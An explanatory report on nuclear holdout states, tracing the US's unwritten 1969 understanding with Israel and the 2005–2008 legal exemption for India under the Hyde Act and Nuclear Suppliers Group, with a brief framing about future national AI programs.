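# Tacit Tolerance and Formal Exemption for Nuclear Holdout States: Israel, India and the Lessons for National AI Programs

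## What rules did nuclear holdout states stand outside?

The nuclear holdout states are India, Israel and Pakistan, which built nuclear weapons and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main international agreement against the spread of these weapons. The United States was one of the treaty's sponsors but still came to terms with two of the three. It reached an unwritten understanding in 1969 with Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Between 2005 and 2008, it changed its own law for India, which had tested its weapons openly, and persuaded the other nuclear exporters to make an exception. The Israeli arrangement is a case of tacit tolerance, in which a power declines to challenge another state's program or speak officially about it, and publishes no decision. India received a formal exemption, which is a published decision, made under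 stated procedures, that a general rule will not apply to a named state. Governments may one day face the same choice over national programs to build advanced AI, whether or not the states concerned acknowledge the programs.

### The treaty and its cutoff date

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets out a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their peaceful nuclear work (Article III). In exchange, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy and to trade in the equipment and knowledge for it (Article IV). All parties, including those with nuclear weapons, undertake to negotiate in good faith toward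 disarmament (Article VI).

Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that definition: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. India first exploded a device in 1974, and Israel has never openly tested one, so neither can join as a nuclear-weapon state. Either could still join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, but only by giving up its weapons and opening all its nuclear material to inspection, as South Africa did in 1991.

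Moving the date would require an amendment, which Article VIII makes close to impossible. A majority of all parties must approve, including each of the five nuclear-weapon states and every party then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Even then, the amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

India objected to this division from the start. The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the 1969 reprint *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The IAEA's list of the votes shows that India abstained. India then refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012). France also abstained and stayed out for more than two decades, but it had tested well before 1967 and could join as a nuclear-weapon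 state at any time.

### Whose obligations were at stake

The NPT binds only the states that join it, so India and Israel, which never signed, did not breach it by building nuclear weapons. Sharon Squassoni (2007), in *The India Nuclear Deal*, contrasted India with Iran, which did sign and which inspectors caught violating its obligations over 18 years. Squassoni, a former State Department nonproliferation official, opposed the India deal but thought this difference justified treating the two countries differently. Her statement that India "has not violated any agreement" goes a little further than her reason supports, since staying out of the NPT means only that India did not violate that treaty. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion, which it called "peaceful," in a reactor Canada had sold it, using heavy water from the United States. Whether that broke India's promises to those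 two suppliers was a separate dispute.

The treaty obligations that matter for both cases are therefore those of the states that dealt with India and Israel. Two articles contain them.

Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone, and from assisting, encouraging or inducing a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make them. Because the definition depends on the 1967 date, India and Israel count as non-nuclear-weapon states for this purpose, whatever they have in their arsenals. American help to either country's weapons program would breach Article I. The article's limits are much less clear. Selling fuel for an Indian power reactor is not help with a bomb, but it could free India's own uranium for military use, and the Congressional Research Service lists possible conflict with Article I among the concerns that the India agreement raised. The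 text also does not settle whether a government "encourages" a program by declining to object to it.

Article III.2 bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment especially designed to process, use or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the IAEA's material accounts and inspections, which check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The article allows trade with states outside the treaty on this condition, but the drafters left the condition vague by not defining "especially designed."

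A group of fifteen supplier states met in Vienna from 1971 to fill the gap. It took the name of its Swiss chairman, Claude Zangger, and its own account appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026). The Zangger Committee drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers safeguards, and it set three conditions for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty:

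- the buyer must not divert the material to nuclear explosives;
- the IAEA must safeguard the exported item and the nuclear material that passes through it;
- the buyer must not re-export the item to another such state unless that state accepts safeguards on it.

These conditions cover the export but not the rest of the buyer's nuclear program. A holdout could run an imported reactor under inspection and an uninspected home-built one nearby. Full-scope safeguards close that gap because they cover all nuclear material, imported or not, in all of a state's peaceful activities. Article III.1 already requires them of the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon members. If exporters also require them of outsiders, a state with an uninspected weapons program cannot buy at all. Much of the diplomacy of the next two decades was about whether exporters would impose that requirement.

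### How the exporters tightened their rules

India's test of May 1974 showed that a country could turn civilian imports into a nuclear explosive. The following month, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger conceded to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy," according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). He then authorized secret talks among the main suppliers. Seven of them (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) met in London in April 1975, and the gathering became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

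France was the hardest country to bring into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It was a major exporter, it had not signed the NPT, and it did not belong to the Zangger Committee, so it could undercut any rule the others adopted. American officials also believed that West Germany and Japan would stay away if France did. The French feared that the others would outvote them and that poorer countries would see the group as a cartel. To persuade them to join, Kissinger promised the French foreign minister in writing that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect existing contracts, and that its meetings would stay confidential. The consensus rule still applies. It lets any member block a new restriction or an exception to an old one, which is why the United States needed every other member's acquiescence to exempt India in 2008.

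To reach consensus, the suppliers first gave up full-scope safeguards. Canada wanted them as a condition of supply in 1975. France refused, calling the idea "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on states that had rejected the treaty, and Kissinger, who had acquiesced in Israel's nuclear program according to the National Security Archive, would not risk losing France over it. The guidelines that the IAEA published in 1978 therefore called for safeguards only on the exported items. They also covered technology as well as hardware and called for restraint in sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce the explosive material for a bomb.

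After that the group did not meet for more than thirteen years. In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Tadeusz Strulak (1993), who had chaired the group's 1992 meeting for Poland, attributed this mainly to commercial interest and noted that countries in both Cold War blocs had tried and failed to revive it. Some exporters began requiring full-scope safeguards on their own: Canada from 1976, the United States from 1978, Japan from 1989 and Germany from 1990. The others finally acted in response to the discovery, around the time of the Gulf War, of how much Iraq had bought on the open market for its weapons program.

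On 3 April 1992, in Warsaw, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the full-scope rule. Under the text in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), suppliers should not authorize trigger-list exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has a safeguards agreement covering all its current and future peaceful nuclear activities. The two exceptions are existing contracts and supplies essential to the safe operation of existing facilities. In practice, the rule ended new nuclear trade with India, Pakistan and Israel, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (2008).

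The NPT's members backed the rule in May 1995, at the conference that extended the treaty indefinitely. Their statement of principles made new supply to non-nuclear-weapon states conditional on full-scope safeguards and a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. This turned an exporters' policy into a standard endorsed by the treaty's members, though it did not amend Article III.2. States that had given up the weapons option could now expect better treatment than states that had not. The NSG's guidelines remain voluntary. In *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the IAEA circulated, the group states that the guidelines are not legally binding, that each government applies them through its national law, and that the group takes no collective decisions on export licenses. The NSG has 48 members, according to the U.S. Nuclear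 Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

### American law

In response to India's test, Congress adopted a full-scope safeguards requirement before the other suppliers did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 wrote it into the Atomic Energy Act, the basic US statute on nuclear trade. The requirement disrupted fuel supplies to Tarapur, where American firms had built two power reactors under a 1963 agreement that guaranteed their fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license further shipments. President Carter sent two more by executive order. The House voted to stop him, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 against doing so. American nuclear exports to India ceased after 1980.

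Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act governs the agreements that must precede any significant nuclear trade. The Congressional Research Service sets out the nine guarantees that such an agreement must contain:

1. Safeguards on whatever the United States transfers continue in perpetuity.
2. A non-nuclear-weapon state accepts full-scope safeguards.
3. The partner uses nothing transferred for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose.
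4. The United States can demand its exports back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or abandons its safeguards agreement.
5. The partner passes nothing on without American consent.
6. It keeps the material physically secure.
7. It does not enrich or reprocess the material without prior approval.
8. The United States approves the storage of plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
9. The same conditions apply to anything the partner produces through the cooperation.

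India could not meet the second guarantee because US law, using the NPT's 1967 cutoff, treats it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and its weapons program ruled out full-scope safeguards. Section 123 lets the president exempt an agreement from any of the nine guarantees by finding that the requirement would seriously prejudice American nonproliferation aims or otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security. An exempted agreement takes effect only if both chambers of Congress vote for it. Section 128 also makes full-scope safeguards a condition of each export license, and Section 129 requires the United States to cut off nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that explodes a device after 10 March 1978, unless the president waives the cutoff.

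The Symington and Glenn amendments restrict foreign aid rather than nuclear trade. Senator Stuart Symington's 1976 amendment bars most economic and military aid to a country that delivers or receives enrichment equipment, material or technology without full-scope safeguards. Senator John Glenn's 1977 amendment does the same for trade in reprocessing technology and also imposes sanctions on a non-nuclear-weapon state that explodes a nuclear device. Both are now in the Arms Export Control Act, as sections 101 and 102. The enrichment and reprocessing provisions apply only to transfers from August 1977 onward. Each amendment takes effect only when the president determines that the forbidden act has occurred, so official silence about a program can have legal as well as diplomatic consequences.

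### The two cases in outline

Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service and from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1963 | The United States and India sign the agreement covering Tarapur |
| July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature; India and Israel stay out |
| 1969 | The United States and Israel reach their unwritten understanding |
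| March 1970 | The NPT enters into force |
| May 1974 | India explodes its first nuclear device |
| April 1975 | Seven suppliers hold the first NSG meeting in London |
| 1976–1978 | Congress passes the Symington and Glenn amendments and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act |
| April 1992 | The NSG adopts the full-scope rule |
| May 1995 | NPT members endorse it |
| May 1998 | India tests nuclear weapons; Pakistan follows |
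| July 2005 | President Bush and Prime Minister Singh announce plans for civil nuclear cooperation |
| December 2006 | Congress authorizes the president to waive parts of the Atomic Energy Act for India |
| September 2008 | The NSG, then 45 states, agrees by consensus to exempt India |
| December 2008 | The US–India agreement enters into force |

Israel's arrangement takes up a single line because it produced no statute, vote or published decision. The United States stopped pressing Israel about its weapons, and Israel kept quiet about having them. The general rules did not change, including the export rules that have barred Israel from most nuclear trade since 1992. India's weapons, by contrast, were public, and the United States set out to change the rules that penalized India for them, working through Congress and the NSG and in published documents. India gained access to the civilian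 nuclear market, though under the treaty it remains a non-nuclear-weapon state.

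## How did the United States come to tolerate Israel's program in silence?

The United States came to tolerate Israel's nuclear weapons through decisions President Richard Nixon made in 1969, mostly against the advice of his senior officials. He settled the matter with Prime Minister Golda Meir in a private meeting that September, and no text of an agreement has appeared. Historians have reconstructed the arrangement from memoranda officials wrote before and after the meeting. Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli program, and William Burr, an analyst at the National Security Archive, have published many of these papers.

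### The dispute over "introduce"

Israel began building the Dimona nuclear center in secret in 1958, and the United States worked out its purpose only in December 1960. Cohen and Burr's *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006) describes the dilemma this created for Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. It was hard to tell Israel to do without a weapon of last resort, because Israel was a small, friendly state whose neighbors vowed to destroy it, and the United States was unwilling to guarantee its borders. But Kennedy feared a world of 20 to 30 nuclear states, and if the United States could not restrain Israel, it would struggle to restrain West Germany. The two administrations settled on yearly American visits to Dimona. The Israelis concealed the weapons work from the visitors, and by late 1966 they had reached the nuclear threshold, although they chose not to test.

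Since 1965 Israel had also promised repeatedly that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, tried to find out what the promise meant while negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets with Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. American officials saw the sale as their last good chance to get Israel to sign the NPT.

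Warnke held that a country introduces nuclear weapons once it has all the physical components of one. Rabin replied that, in his personal view, introduction required a test or an official public acknowledgement. (In Cohen and Burr's 2006 account he required both; in their later account either was enough.) Under Rabin's definition, Israel could build an arsenal without breaking its promise as long as it kept the arsenal hidden. Johnson told Warnke to back off, and in the letters that completed the sale each government reserved its own interpretation. Warnke told Cohen years later that Rabin's definition had made him realize Israel already had the bomb.

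### The Pentagon's case for pressure

Warnke stayed on for a few weeks under Nixon, and on 15 February 1969 he wrote to the new secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, that Israel had nuclear weapons or was very close to having them. The memorandum is in Burr and Cohen's *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (2014). Warnke asked for a "serious, concerted, and sustained effort" to make Israel stop, beginning with a direct approach by the president. He expected intense resistance and thought the United States would have to apply heavy pressure.

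Laird agreed, and by March he was warning colleagues that Israel might have both nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them within the year. Ralph Earle (1969), of Laird's staff, set out terms in a memorandum of 29 March, *Stopping the Introduction of Nuclear Weapons Into the Middle East*. He proposed that the United States tell Israel to "cease-and-desist" from certain nuclear and missile activities, give private assurances and eventually sign the NPT. In return, Israel would get a steady supply of arms. Earle wanted Nixon and Meir to confirm the deal in an exchange of letters and supplied drafts. If Nixon had accepted, the two governments would have had a written but secret agreement.

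The State Department was equally worried about the program but doubted that pressure would work. Joseph Sisco, its senior official for the Middle East, thought that only a threat to the whole relationship might change Israeli policy, and that such a threat would cause a political storm in the United States. Lesser steps, such as holding back weapons, would be "futile and probably counterproductive."

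On 11 April Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, brought the argument under White House control by ordering a formal study, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). Even its title stayed classified until 2006. Kissinger excluded from the study the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was responsible for nonproliferation, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which carried out the Dimona visits. Burr and Cohen suspect that he feared the arms control agency's director would side with Laird.

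The departments replied on 30 May. They agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and promise not to produce nuclear weapons. State wanted to begin with persuasion and turn to tougher measures if Israel did not respond, while the Pentagon wanted to make more demands, sooner and more firmly.

Even the officials who favored pressuring Israel were asking for less than disarmament. At a meeting on 26 June, David Packard, Laird's deputy, said that if Israel signed the NPT and promised not to deploy nuclear weapons, "we could live with a secret research and development program." An options paper for Nixon in early July described making Israel give up its program as unrealistic. The stated aim would instead be to stop Israel from assembling complete explosive devices. Much of the internal argument was therefore about the last step of building a bomb, which would have been very hard for outsiders to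 verify.

Packard argued for pressure most forcefully in a memorandum to Laird on 14 July. Failing to press Israel, he wrote, "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel" that left American security in Israeli hands. He attached a plan for him and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, to meet Rabin at least twice. At the first meeting they would raise the NPT and Israel's nuclear intentions without mentioning the Phantoms. If Rabin stonewalled, they would tell him at the second meeting that Israel's silence put future arms supplies in question. Packard believed that the Pentagon's leaders, Richardson, Kissinger and the CIA director, Richard Helms, all supported the plan.

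### Nixon's choice

Two days later Kissinger told Richardson by telephone that Nixon was "leery" of using the Phantoms as leverage. No document explains why. Nixon had shown little enthusiasm for the treaty. On 5 February, when he decided to ratify it, he forbade officials to make plans to pressure other countries to join, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), the document collection that accompanied Cohen and Burr's article. Morton Halperin, who worked for Kissinger, recalled Kissinger saying that any country with serious security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere.

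The best guide to the White House's reasoning is an undated memorandum from Kissinger to Nixon, whose enclosures are dated 19 July. Kissinger still thought that Israel might sign the NPT and promise not to possess nuclear weapons in exchange for the Phantoms. To make the treaty easier to accept, he suggested telling the Israelis that its loopholes would let them continue weapons research. If nothing could stop the program, he thought it might be enough to keep Israel's weapons from becoming an established international fact, because "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." According to The Washington Times (2009), which dates the memorandum to 7 July, his reason was that an Israeli test or announcement might lead the Soviet Union to offer the Arab states a nuclear guarantee.

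The evidence that this memorandum was the origin of the policy is thin. The file does not show whether Nixon ever saw it, and he had already ruled out using the Phantoms by 16 July. Kissinger may have been supplying reasons for a choice Nixon had already made.

Packard and Richardson met Rabin on 29 July. Richardson called the Israeli program a potential "tragedy for the Middle East." He asked Rabin whether Israel would sign the NPT, whether it would promise not to possess nuclear weapons, and whether it would refrain for three years from producing or deploying its Jericho missile. Rabin answered none of them, and pointed out instead that the Dimona visits already gave the United States a close look at Israel's nuclear work. Kennedy had wanted the visits as a check on the program, but Rabin was now using them as an argument for leaving it alone. The Americans refused Rabin's request to deliver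 the Phantoms a month early but did not threaten the sale itself.

Burr and Cohen conclude that Nixon's decision left the United States "with no leverage whatsoever." The documents support that judgment but do not show that the leverage would have worked. By September the State Department had told Nixon, in a paper cleared by the intelligence agencies, that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb." To enforce a promise not to possess nuclear weapons, the United States might have had to make Israel dismantle weapons it had already built, which would have been much harder than preventing their assembly.

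### The Nixon–Meir meeting

Nixon and Meir met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969, while Kissinger was in another room with Rabin and Secretary of State William Rogers. Nixon later told the American ambassador in Tel Aviv that he had dictated a record. When the ambassador and Sisco asked for it, Kissinger wrote on their request that he had never seen the record. No record of the meeting has turned up in either country's archives. Rabin wrote in his memoirs that the understandings were informal and unrecorded, and Meir refused for the rest of her life to describe the conversation.

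The most direct evidence is in the memoranda Kissinger wrote for Nixon over the next six weeks. According to these, Nixon told Meir that his main concern was that Israel "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons or undertake a nuclear test program." The word "visible" brought the American position close to Rabin's definition and away from Warnke's. Meir said that Israel would not decide on the NPT until after its elections and would not deploy missiles for at least three years.

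Cohen and Burr call the rest of their reconstruction informed speculation. They think Nixon asked Meir to be candid, that she acknowledged in some form that Israel had a weapons capability, and that she may have described the weapons as a last resort. Some evidence supports this. Meir had argued since the early 1960s that Israel should tell the Americans the truth, and in 1992 Nixon said on television that he knew for certain Israel had the bomb but would not reveal his source.

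In early October Rabin answered the questions from July. Asked whether Israel would promise not to possess nuclear weapons, he said it "will not become a nuclear power." Kissinger asked him how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin said only that the Israelis preferred their own wording. He later defined "introduction" as the change from a non-nuclear-weapons country into a nuclear-weapons country.

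Kissinger advised Nixon to accept this because it sounded like the language of the NPT. The administration could then say that Israel had assured the United States it would remain a non-nuclear state as the treaty defines one, which would give the administration an internal "rationale for standing down." The assurance meant very little, because the NPT counts a state as nuclear only if it exploded a device before 1967, and Israel could therefore have any number of weapons and still qualify as non-nuclear.

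Pressure over the treaty continued for a time. In October Nixon approved a message urging Meir to make "a vigorous personal effort" to get her cabinet to approve the treaty, and in January 1970 Sisco and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to press Israel to sign. On 23 February Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of the September conversation, Israel had no intention of signing. He also asked Kissinger to assure him that the United States would not link the NPT to arms sales. Kissinger was noncommittal. The NPT came into force ten days later.

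### The terms

The terms below are historians' reconstructions, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Term | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Israel does not test | Kissinger's memoranda on what Nixon told Meir |
| Israel does not declare its weapons or display them | The word "visible" in the same memoranda, Rabin's definition of introduction, and Israeli conduct since |
| Israel does not deploy strategic missiles before 1972 | Rabin's reply of October 1969 |
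| The United States does not press Israel to sign the NPT | Rabin's statement of February 1970 and the end of American pressure; no written American promise |
| The United States does not challenge the program in public | American conduct since |

In *Israel*, a study of the country's nuclear policy, Cohen (2008) described the outcome as an almost entirely tacit code of conduct and added that Israel committed not to threaten anyone with the weapons. He thought Washington at first only tolerated the Israeli bomb but over the decades came to accept and perhaps quietly endorse it. Cohen and Burr write that the United States also gave Israel some political cover at the NPT's review conferences.

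Israel gave up little that it wanted to do. Levi Eshkol, prime minister from 1963 to 1969, had already prohibited a full-yield test to keep Israel's promise not to introduce nuclear weapons credible. Cohen also found a security motive for restraint: an open Israeli bomb might have pushed Arab states to build their own, and Israel, being so small, would be far more vulnerable in a nuclear exchange than its neighbors. Israel's own interests therefore favored keeping the agreement, which helps explain why it has lasted so long without a text or means of enforcement.

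### How the silence was kept

The White House ended the Dimona visits soon after Rabin's message of February 1970. By then they were of little use as inspections. The last team, in the summer of 1969, reported that Israeli restrictions had prevented a full examination and complained that its own government was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort." Lower-level officials did not know that the policy had changed, and in June 1970 one at the State Department was still trying to schedule the next visit. Laird recalled that Kissinger kept the proposal off the agenda of the senior committee because he feared being outvoted. The understanding was so secret that US officials working on Israel could not follow it deliberately and learned of it when their proposals were ignored.

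By 1975 the State Department was applying the same reticence to Congress. A congressman had asked what the department knew about Israel's program. The CIA had already stated its belief that Israel "has already produced nuclear weapons," but department officials preferred a much vaguer answer. They worried that a clear statement, if it leaked, "would have the effect of fact" and cause serious political trouble in the Middle East and among allies. The department refused to endorse the CIA's estimate even in a classified hearing.

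Israel enforces its side of the arrangement at home through military censorship. Cohen reported in 2008 that journalists could not state as fact that the country had nuclear weapons and had to attribute any mention of them to "foreign sources." Israeli coverage still follows this pattern. ynet's *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* ("A new round structure in Dimona," 2026) attributed its figures on the arsenal to estimates by American experts. Israel also made no public display of its nuclear capability during the 1973 war, although senior officials reportedly considered using a nuclear weapon when Egypt and Syria attacked.

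American officials speak more freely once they have left office. Nixon did so in 1992, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* cites a 2012 interview with Jimmy Carter and a 2016 report that former secretary of state Colin Powell had acknowledged the Israeli weapons. Serving officials still hold to the policy. In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that most of the world believes Israel has nuclear weapons, but that the United States does not discuss them officially because Israel has never admitted to them, according to Arutz Sheva's *מחקר* ("Study"). The State Department had similarly referred 30 Democrats in Congress to the Israeli government after they asked in May about Israel's capability and about American policies restricting what government employees may say on the subject, The National reported.

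### Silence and American aid law

The Symington and Glenn amendments gave later administrations a further reason to stay silent, because the amendments cut off aid to Israel only if the president makes a formal finding about it. The silence cannot have begun as a way around them, though, because Congress passed them years after the Nixon–Meir meeting.

Even if a president did examine the facts, the amendments may not apply to Israel. Possessing nuclear weapons does not trigger them. The reprocessing provision covers only transfers from August 1977 onward, and Israel built its underground reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium for weapons, earlier, as part of the original Dimona project. On this reading, a president could state publicly that Israel has nuclear weapons and continue sending aid.

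Anyone arguing that the law does apply has to point to a later event, either an import of reprocessing or enrichment equipment after August 1977 or a nuclear explosion. Official acknowledgement of the arsenal would prove neither, but it would make it harder for an administration to avoid asking how Israel had maintained its weapons and whether it had ever tested one, a question that came up in 1979.

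### Vela, Vanunu and Olmert

On 22 September 1979 an American surveillance satellite, Vela 6911, detected a double flash over the ocean between Africa and Antarctica, consistent with a nuclear explosion. The journalist Arvind Dilawar, drawing on a 2021 paper by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, writes that US intelligence believed Israel had tested a weapon with logistical help from South Africa. A month after the flash, the National Security Council produced a memorandum on the "South Atlantic Nuclear Event," which the Nuclear Threat Initiative cites. A panel assembled by President Carter then rejected the conclusion that Israel had tested a weapon.

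If the flash was an Israeli test, Israel broke the best-documented term of the 1969 understanding and gave President Carter grounds for sanctions under the Glenn amendment. Because the intelligence agencies and the panel disagreed, Carter did not have to choose between enforcing the law and protecting the arrangement. The arrangement survived an ambiguous signal, but nobody knows what the United States would have done about a test that Israel could not deny.

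Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, broke the secrecy in 1986 by describing the plant to the Sunday Times of London. The newspaper used his information to estimate that Israel had produced more than 100 warheads. An Israeli court convicted him of treason and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, according to Arab News' *How long can Israel's policy of deliberate nuclear ambiguity hold?* Ahron Bregman, a historian interviewed by Arab News, saw the punishment as a sign that the weapons were real.

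Vanunu's disclosures in 1986 undid much of Kissinger's original reasoning. Kissinger had wanted to prevent public knowledge of the program, and now anyone could read a detailed account of it. But Vanunu did not speak for Israel, so the Israeli government could stay silent and the United States could still avoid asking. Since then, the arrangement has depended on both governments refusing to confirm an open secret.

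Israel also came close to confirming its arsenal in December 2006. Asked about Iran's program in light of Israel's own arsenal, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert questioned whether Iran's ambition to have nuclear weapons could be on the same level "as America, France, Israel, Russia." Taken literally, the remark listed Israel among the nuclear powers. Neither Israel nor the United States treated it as a declaration, and the policy continued, even after Heritage Minister Amichai Eliyahu spoke of dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza in November 2023. Evidently, a careless remark, even from a prime minister, counts as introducing nuclear weapons only if one of the two governments decides that it does.

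### What Israel is thought to have today

Israel has about 90 nuclear warheads, according to an estimate by Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the FAS, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 10 November 2026. Michael Horovitz noted in *Israel has some 90 nuclear bombs* that the figure has barely changed in five years. In the same series, Kristensen and Norris (2014), in *Nuclear Notebook*, put the stockpile at about 80 and thought that many public claims about the arsenal were exaggerated. According to the Arms Control Association, the FAS noted in 2007 that other estimates ranged from 70 to 400 warheads, with the lower end more likely to be accurate.

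The higher figures usually come from dividing Israel's plutonium by the amount needed for one weapon. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that Israel had accumulated 800 to 1,000 kilograms by the start of 2025. At 4 to 5 kilograms per warhead, that is enough for 160 to 250 weapons. Horovitz describes these as additional to the existing 90 warheads, but the calculation uses Israel's whole plutonium stock. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle do not treat this range as a warhead count. They think Israel holds part of the plutonium in reserve, and that the number of warheads also depends on its military needs and on how many missiles and aircraft can carry them.

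Israel is estimated to have up to 50 Jericho missiles, and perhaps one or two of its F-16 squadrons have a nuclear role. Its six Dolphin-class submarines may also be able to launch nuclear weapons. The warheads are probably single-stage designs that use a small fusion reaction to boost a fission explosion, though full hydrogen bombs have not been ruled out. These estimates are uncertain because Israel publishes nothing to check them against.

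The Dimona reactor, which makes the plutonium, started up in the 1960s with an expected life of about 40 years. Satellite images from 2021 showed the largest construction project at the site in decades, and images from 2026 show a new circular structure about as wide as the existing reactor. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle see no indication so far that it is a reactor and suggest it could be a storage tank. Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies judged that a structure on the excavated ground was "probably a reactor," but conceded that his evidence was circumstantial.

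If Israel needs a new reactor, the 1969 understanding will not help it buy one. The United States agreed to stop objecting to the program but did not exempt Israel from the exporters' full-scope safeguards rule.

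## How was India's exemption written into law?

India, unlike Israel, obtained an exemption from the full-scope safeguards rule, a process that took a little over three years. The exemption required action by three bodies. Congress controlled American nuclear exports, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had to agree by consensus to relax their common guidelines, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to negotiate inspections for the sites India was willing to open.

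### The joint statement and the separation plan

On 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh issued a joint statement of what each would do. According to the Congressional Research Service, Bush promised to work for "full civil nuclear energy cooperation with India," to ask Congress to change US law, and to press other governments to change the international rules. He also agreed to encourage other countries to consider fueling the reactors at Tarapur, which the United States had opposed until then.

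Singh promised that India would separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and place the civilian sites under IAEA safeguards. India would also sign an Additional Protocol for the civilian sites, giving inspectors more information and access. It would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, tighten its export controls, and refrain from selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. It would also work toward a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs.

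The statement did not change any law. Some members of Congress wanted closer relations with India but doubted that nuclear trade was the way to achieve them. Representative Jim Leach suggested supporting a permanent Indian seat on the UN Security Council instead. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Burns told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that India itself had made nuclear cooperation "the central issue in the new partnership."

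In March 2006 the two governments agreed on a plan for India to place 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors under safeguards. Existing agreements already covered six of these, so the plan added eight, all built by India. India kept the other eight power reactors outside safeguards, along with its fast breeder reactors, enrichment plants and most of its reprocessing. It also excluded the research reactor that had made the plutonium for the 1974 explosion, and planned to shut that reactor down in 2010.

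India left a facility off the civilian list if it stood inside a larger complex of strategic importance, even if the facility itself normally did no strategic work. India also treated a connection to the electricity grid as irrelevant to the classification, so the "military" reactors could go on supplying civilian customers. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice argued that putting more reactors under safeguards meant more transparency and better security. But the plants closest to bomb production stayed outside safeguards, and India alone would decide whether to declare future reactors civilian. Its main incentive to do so was foreign help, which only safeguarded sites could receive.

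### The Hyde Act

The law first changed on 18 December 2006, when Bush signed the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006*. The House had passed its version by 359 to 68 and the Senate its own by 85 to 12, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*. The final text passed the House by 330 to 59 and the Senate by unanimous consent.

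The Hyde Act allowed the president to exempt an agreement with India from the full-scope safeguards guarantee in Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, but it did not itself permit any trade. The other eight guarantees still applied. The president could also waive the full-scope safeguards requirement for export licenses under Section 128. He could waive the Section 129 export cutoff for India's continuing weapons work and for anything India had done before 18 July 2005, including its 1998 tests.

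Before using these powers, the president had to determine that seven things had happened:

1. India had produced a credible separation plan and filed a declaration of its civilian sites with the IAEA.
2. India and the IAEA had completed every legal step short of signature toward permanent safeguards on those sites.
3. They were making substantial progress on an Additional Protocol.
4. India was working actively with the United States for an early treaty ending the production of fissile material for weapons.
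5. India was supporting efforts to stop enrichment and reprocessing technology from spreading.
6. India was securing its nuclear materials and technology, including through export controls that matched the guidelines of the NSG and of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile exports.
7. The NSG had decided by consensus to permit supply to India.

Congress required an NSG decision, which in effect gave every other member of the group a veto over American nuclear exports to India. The act also barred any transfer inconsistent with NSG guidelines in force at the time. In his signing statement (2006), Bush said he would treat that restriction as advisory because it might unconstitutionally give legislative power to an international body. He also declined to adopt the act's statements of policy as his own. Rice and other officials nevertheless told Congress repeatedly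 that the United States would follow the NSG's guidelines.

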